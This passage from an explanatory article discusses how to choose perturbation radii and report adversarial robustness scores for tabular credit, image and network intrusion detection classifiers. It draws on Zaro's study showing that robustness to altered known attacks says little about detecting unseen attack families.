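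The list also mixes the question of which features a lender should use with the question of which features an attacker can change. He and colleagues would forbid an attack from changing gender or age to influence a loan, partly because this would introduce bias. That is a good reason for a lender not to use those features, but it won't stop a fraudster from lying about them. If nobody will inspect the application, the attacker doesn't need to be subtle, so Kireev and colleagues would limit what the attack costs instead of requiring the altered application to resemble the original.

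None of these measures establishes that the true label stays the same. For a picture, researchers can ask people what they see. For an altered loan application, the true label is whether the applicant would repay, which a labeller can't tell from the row. That label also depends on why the numbers changed. If an applicant who earns 30,000 falsely reports 80,000, the chance of repayment stays the same, even if the new row is far outside the box. But if the applicant gets a better job and really earns 80,000, the right decision may change, even if the new row is inside the box.

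The liar and the honest applicant can submit the same row, so a model that sees only the row can't treat them differently, though the lender could tell them apart by checking a payslip. Training the model to be robust to changes in income would protect the lender from the liar by making the model rely less on income, but it would also hurt honest applicants whose income has risen.

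## Choosing a radius and stating the result

Anyone who publishes a robustness score should be able to explain why they tested at that radius. The usual reasons are measurement error, how much an attacker can change, the need to keep the true label the same, and convention. These reasons support different claims and, for the invented loan applicant, lead to very different radii.

### Grounds for a radius

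Measurement error gives the smallest radii. If the lender's payslips can be out by 500, income can be wrong by 0.001 on the min-max scale. An age in completed years can be out by almost a year, or 0.017. Searching for the worst error of that size makes sense even without an attacker, because random tests are unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random cases, which a million tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. But a radius based on measurement error doesn't support claims about fraud, because a dishonest applicant can misstate values by more than that.

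A claim about security needs a radius based on how much the attacker can change the input. The loan applicant can close all six open accounts, a change of 0.2, so a radius of 0.1 is too small for that feature. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) applies this reasoning to software that looks for attacks in network traffic. Zaro argues that attackers who control the sending computer could plausibly double a typical feature, and bases the largest radius in the main results on that change. This shows that changes of that size are realistic, but not that attackers can't make larger ones.

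An evaluator can count every changed answer as an error only if the perturbations preserve the true label. Suppose again that only people who earn more than 50,000 repay their loans. The radius for the applicant's income then can't exceed 0.04. So the three grounds suggest radii of 0.017 or less, 0.2 and 0.04, depending on the feature, and none suggests 0.1.

A radius chosen by convention is useful only for comparing a result with other published results at the same radius. That is a good reason to use a customary value, as long as nobody presents the score as an estimate of what an attacker could do.

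Researchers also choose a radius by its effect on the model. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tried five radii on min-max scaled data from the lender Lending Club. They picked 0.1 because it did noticeable damage without making the model collapse. This helps when comparing defences, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But they would have picked a larger radius for a more robust model, so the choice reveals little about applicants.

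They also chose the radius using attacks that could change every feature, then used it for attacks on only a few features that applicants could manipulate, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, was about 0.90 without an attack and 0.74 under PGD with a radius of 0.1 when every feature could change. When only the features applicants could manipulate were allowed to change, the AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.87, so most of the drop that had justified a radius of 0.1 disappeared.

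### Customary radii and current scores

For images, most published scores use the radii of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of the leaderboard's defended models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset and limit.

| Data and limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
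|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better. The ImageNet score is higher than the CIFAR-100 score, but it was measured at half the radius, so it doesn't show that ImageNet is easier to defend.

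The gap in the last column matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy a defended model, but part of it arises because the best ordinary models use different architectures. Bunzel therefore also compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture. The defended models were still less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the dataset and limit.

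Tabular data has no comparable standard. These are some of the radii in recent work:

| Source | Scaling | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | share of each feature's range | 1/30 |
| Niewzwaag and colleagues | min-max | 0.1 |
| *TabAttackBench* | min-max | 0.01 to 1 |
| Baviskar | standardised | 0.05 |
| Zeng and colleagues | standardised | 0.1 |
| Rajhans and Khawarey | standardised | up to 0.3 |
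| Nassiri and colleagues | standardised | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Zaro | logged, then standardised | 0.05 to 0.5 |

Three of these studies test at a radius of 0.1 but on three different scales, so even their scores at that radius aren't comparable. *TabAttackBench* tests radii up to 1, which on min-max features allows an attack to change any feature to any value in its range.

### Reporting a curve

A model that scores well at one radius can do much worse at a slightly larger one. When Niewzwaag and colleagues let every feature change, the AUC under PGD fell gradually at first, from 0.86 at a radius of 0.02 to 0.83 at 0.05 and 0.74 at 0.1. It then dropped to 0.36 at 0.2, which is worse than chance, and to 0.07 at 0.4. Accuracy fell only from 76% to 74% between 0.1 and 0.2. About four in five borrowers in the data repaid their loans, so a model can be right about most borrowers while ranking the risky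 ones very badly.

The choice of radius can also decide which model looks best. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and 10 ImageNet classifiers at a range of radii. As the radius changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places under L2 limits, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two places under L-infinity limits. They found only one pair of L-infinity curves that crossed above the standard radius, so most ranking changes under that norm probably happen below it.

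One proposal ranks models without relying on a single radius. For each image, it finds the smallest change that fools each model and keeps the largest of these distances. These distances give the curve of accuracy against radius for an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. A real model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. The score still involves a choice of radii, because it gives equal weight to every radius up to the one at which the imaginary model fails on its last image. Some of those radii may allow changes large enough to alter what an image shows. Someone who cares about 8/255 still needs to read the real model's curve at that radius.

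A curve can also save computing time, because a longer search can only lower it. Suppose an evaluator has tested an old model with 12,000 queries per image and a new one with 4,000. If the new model's curve is below the old one's everywhere, more queries can't raise it. The evaluator can reject the new model without running them, provided the longer search came close to the old model's true robustness.

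A short table can serve as a curve. The lender's table might list the model's score with no attack, at half the chosen radius, at the chosen radius, at double that radius, and at a radius large enough that the model should fail.

### Robustness under other norms

A curve over L-infinity radii still covers only one kind of limit. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L1 limit of 12 lets the attacker change 12 color values from one end of their range to the other. Robustness at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, guarantees robustness only to changes with an L1 or L2 size of at most 0.031.

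Scionis and colleagues tested the same networks under several norms. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for four of them, measured with their strongest attack ensemble.

| Limit used in training | L1 at 12 | L2 at 0.5 | L-infinity at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

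The fairest comparison is between the networks trained on L-infinity and L2 attacks, because they share an architecture and come from the same earlier work. The L-infinity network is 13 points better than the L2 network under L-infinity and 39 points worse under L1. A fifth network, trained to withstand changes to a limited number of pixels, was the most robust of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under L0 limits, but it misclassified every image at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

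Training on several norms at once has limited benefit. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one kind of perturbation necessarily reduces robustness to another. When they trained a network for handwritten digits on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks, its robust accuracy was only 50%, partly because training had made its gradients misleading. They also designed attacks that combine two kinds of perturbation, which lowered accuracy further.

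The strictest summary of such tests is union accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model withstands the attacks under every norm. It can't be calculated from the separate scores, because it depends on how much the failures overlap. If a model withstands L-infinity attacks on 60% of inputs and L1 attacks on 60%, its union accuracy could be anything from 20% to 60%. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that leading CIFAR-10 models lose 23.5 percentage points when judged by their worst norm.

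A union accuracy needs a radius for every norm. *S2O* (2026) uses two sets of radii on CIFAR-10. The first is 2/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, and the second is 8/255, 1.5 and 12, in the same order. The L-infinity radius is four times as large in the second set, so a union accuracy on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret without its radii.

### A complete example from network security

Zaro's study shows that readers need to know a lot about a robustness score to interpret it, and that they may learn little about new attacks even from a very high one. Its detectors classify flows, records that each summarise the traffic of one connection. Zaro took a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of harmless and malicious traffic, and removed duplicates, which left about 1.7 million flows.

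Each flow has 82 features, and Zaro let the attacker change 42 of them. These cover the number, size and timing of the packets the attacker sends, the duration of the flow, and sizes and rates for the flow as a whole. The other 40 stay fixed because they depend mainly on the victim's replies or on how network software builds packets.

Zaro trained a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer. Each model raises an alarm when its score for a flow passes a threshold, which Zaro set so that about 1% of harmless flows would raise an alarm. Without an adversarial attack, all four detected at least 99.9% of malicious flows of the kinds they had trained on.

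The radius applies after Zaro took the logarithm of 1 + |x| for each feature value x, restored the sign and standardised the result. The attacker can therefore multiply or divide 1 + |x| by up to a factor set by the radius. For the median changeable feature, this factor is 1.18 at a radius of 0.05, 1.9 at 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5. Doubling the radius squares the factor, so at 0.1 it is 1.18², or about 1.4. At that radius, a feature with this factor and a value of 999 could rise to about 1,390 or fall to about 720.

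The factors vary a lot between features. At a radius of 0.5, the middle half of features have factors from 2.4 to 13, which implies about 1.2 to 1.7 at 0.1. Zaro treats 0.5 as a stress test rather than a realistic attack and leaves it out of the main robustness score.

### Detection at each radius

Zaro attacked the neural networks with PGD calculated on the networks themselves, and with both PGD and the one-step gradient method calculated on a substitute network. Another attack, SimBA, uses only a detector's scores. It goes through the features in random order, tries moving each up or down by the full radius, and keeps any move that lowers the score. For the tree models, Zaro added a search that tries values on either side of each model's thresholds. After every attack, the code clipped values to the range of the training data, rounded whole-number features, and put each minimum, mean and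 maximum in the right order.

The table gives the detection rate under the most successful attack at each radius, averaged over five runs. The last column shows a control in which each changeable feature moved by the full radius in a random direction.

| Detector | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Random directions, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
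| Convolutional network | 99.3% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 96.7% |
| Transformer | 99.4% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 98.8% |

At a radius of 0.1 the four detectors perform almost identically, but at 0.5 the convolutional network misses four flows in five. The direction of the changes causes nearly all of these misses, since the network still detects 96.7% of flows in the control, which uses random changes of the same size.

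For the tree models, Zaro also ran an exact search at 0.2 and 0.5, on up to 200 flows per kind of attack in each run. At 0.2, the search proved that no permitted change evades the random forest on at least 99.8% of flows, or XGBoost on 100.0% (rounded). At 0.5, the shares were 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. Zaro didn't run the search at 0.1, but the proofs at 0.2 also hold there because the box at 0.1 lies inside the box at 0.2.

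The shares of flows proven robust at 0.2 are slightly higher than the 99.7% that both models scored under the threshold search. An attack can't succeed on a flow proven robust within the same box, so the two tests must differ in their flows, constraints or averaging. The gap is too small to matter here. Zaro suggests that the trees may be robust because many of their thresholds apply to features the attacker can't change, but does not test this.

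No exact search covers the neural networks, and their scores may be too high. At a radius of 0.2, SimBA reduced the convolutional network's detection to 90.9%, while PGD reduced it only to 97.0% despite having full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues treat a result like this as a warning that the gradient search has gone wrong. The comparison isn't strict, because Zaro ran SimBA on a smaller sample with a larger share of the rarer attacks, which are harder for the networks to detect. Still, a stronger search would probably lower the networks' scores.

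### Impossible flows

Some features are calculated from others. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such identities, which held for every unaltered test flow. Averaged across the identities, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke a given identity, depending on the attack and the radius. The rate was at least 74% even at the smallest radius, 0.05.

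Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The results changed little. At radii up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate stayed at 99.8% for both tree models, rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the transformer. The tree figures exclude the threshold search, which Zaro didn't repeat. An extra constraint can't help an attacker who searches perfectly, so the transformer's lower score is probably due to chance in the search.

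Constraints sometimes matter more. Zeng and colleagues measured how well a neural network picked out rare frauds among online card payments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network scored 0.433 without an attack and 0.075 under an attack with a radius of 0.1 and no other constraints. When they discarded impossible rows after the attack, the score returned to 0.433 because no successful attacks were left. When the attack was restricted to valid rows and to features a fraudster could change, the score was 0.412.

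Carlini and colleagues write that if a model fails under a norm limit, it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The card-payment result is an exception, since nearly all the damage disappeared under realistic limits.

On loans from Lending Club, by contrast, discarding impossible rows afterwards would have greatly understated the vulnerability. It left an average of 3.7 successful attacks, whereas an attack that obeyed the constraints throughout found 2,832. This step can also change which model looks best. Under Square Attack on the card payments, the neural network was the most robust of three models and XGBoost the least, but discarding impossible rows reversed that order.

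### Attacks of a new kind

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks to stand in for zero-day attacks, which are kinds of attack a detector has never seen. To check whether this worked, Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data, retrained each detector and tested it on the missing family. The results were so different that they became the subject of the study.

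| Detector | Known attacks, altered by up to 0.2 | Unseen families, average of six | Unseen DoS | Unseen port scans | Unseen password guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 98.8% | 48.1% | 57.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 3.8% | 6.9% | 2.3% |

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack tries to overwhelm a server with traffic, and a distributed DoS attack does this from many computers at once. All four detectors caught every unseen distributed attack, probably because these attacks resemble the ordinary DoS attacks still in the training data. Most of the other attack families differ more from the remaining training data. A box around a known attack contains only flows close to it, so testing inside the box gives little information about attacks outside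 it.

The robustness score doesn't reliably show which detector to buy either. The two tree models have the same score, but the random forest catches almost twice as many flows from unseen families. The transformer is more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse on unseen families. The tree models do better than the neural networks on both measures, but with only four models, that could be chance.

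The detectors' results vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four, although only the sample of flows and the network's random starting point had changed. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did worse, though they might seem better suited to new attacks. Two of them caught 10.5% and 4.6% of unseen attacks on average at the same false-alarm rate.

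Zaro repeated the main experiment on a second traffic dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with every detector except the transformer. The gap between robustness and detection of unseen families was 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network.

### Limits of the study

The main robustness scores rest on a random split of the data, so flows from the same attack session can appear in both training and testing. Zaro also trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested them on the rest. With this split, the convolutional network's lowest detection rate at radii up to 0.2 fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while the tree models' rates fell by less than two percentage points. About 1.5% of harmless flows in the later traffic set off an alarm, compared with the intended 1%. The gap between seen and unseen families stayed about the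 same size.

Zaro altered feature values rather than real traffic, so a flow that satisfies all eight identities may still be impossible to produce with any sequence of packets. Some of the 42 changeable features, such as average packet size, also depend partly on the victim's replies. Freezing those features would restrict the attacker, which could only raise the true robustness and widen the gap.

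Two of the six families are very small, with 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks per test, so their separate results mean little. Without them, the gap is still 24 to 66 points. Zaro used fairly small models and tested no defences, so the study doesn't show whether training on altered attacks would help a detector recognise new ones.

### Wording a robustness claim

Before writing the claim, the evaluator should check that the score is possible. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy without an attack, because an attacker can always leave an input unchanged. After training on attacked loan applications, Niewzwaag and colleagues' neural network classified 87% to 88% of attacked applications correctly, while an ordinary network classified 82% of unaltered ones correctly. Their attack pushed applications towards "fully paid", which may have left traces that revealed the right answer, or helped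 the network with borrowers who really did repay. Whatever the cause, such a figure doesn't measure performance under the worst permitted change.

A complete claim about Zaro's convolutional network might read:

> The network detected 99.3% of flows from known kinds of attack after SimBA, the strongest of four adversarial attacks tried, had altered them. This is the average of five runs of 2,253 flows on corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, with the alarm threshold set for 1% false positives. SimBA could change any of 42 of the 82 features by up to 0.1 in standardised log units, a factor of about 1.4 for the median changeable feature. It kept values within the training range and whole numbers whole, but did not enforce fixed relations between features.

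The sentence is long, but leaving out any part of it would let a reader assume something more favourable. Even in full, it doesn't support these claims:

- **No change within 0.1 evades the network on those 99.3% of flows.** SimBA tries only some of the permitted changes, and no exact search covered this model.
- **The network withstands slightly larger changes.** Detection fell to 90.9% at 0.2 and 18.7% at 0.5.
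- **It withstands large changes to a few features.** The test limited every feature to the same small radius.
- **Real attackers will fail.** They may be able to exceed the radius, and nobody tested the network on altered traffic.
- **It is more robust than a credit model that scores 90% at 0.1.** The data, the scaling and the changeable features all differ.
- **It will detect new kinds of attack.** It caught 25.8% of flows from unseen families on average.
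- **Most of its alarms are genuine.** If one flow in 1,000 is malicious, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every real one.
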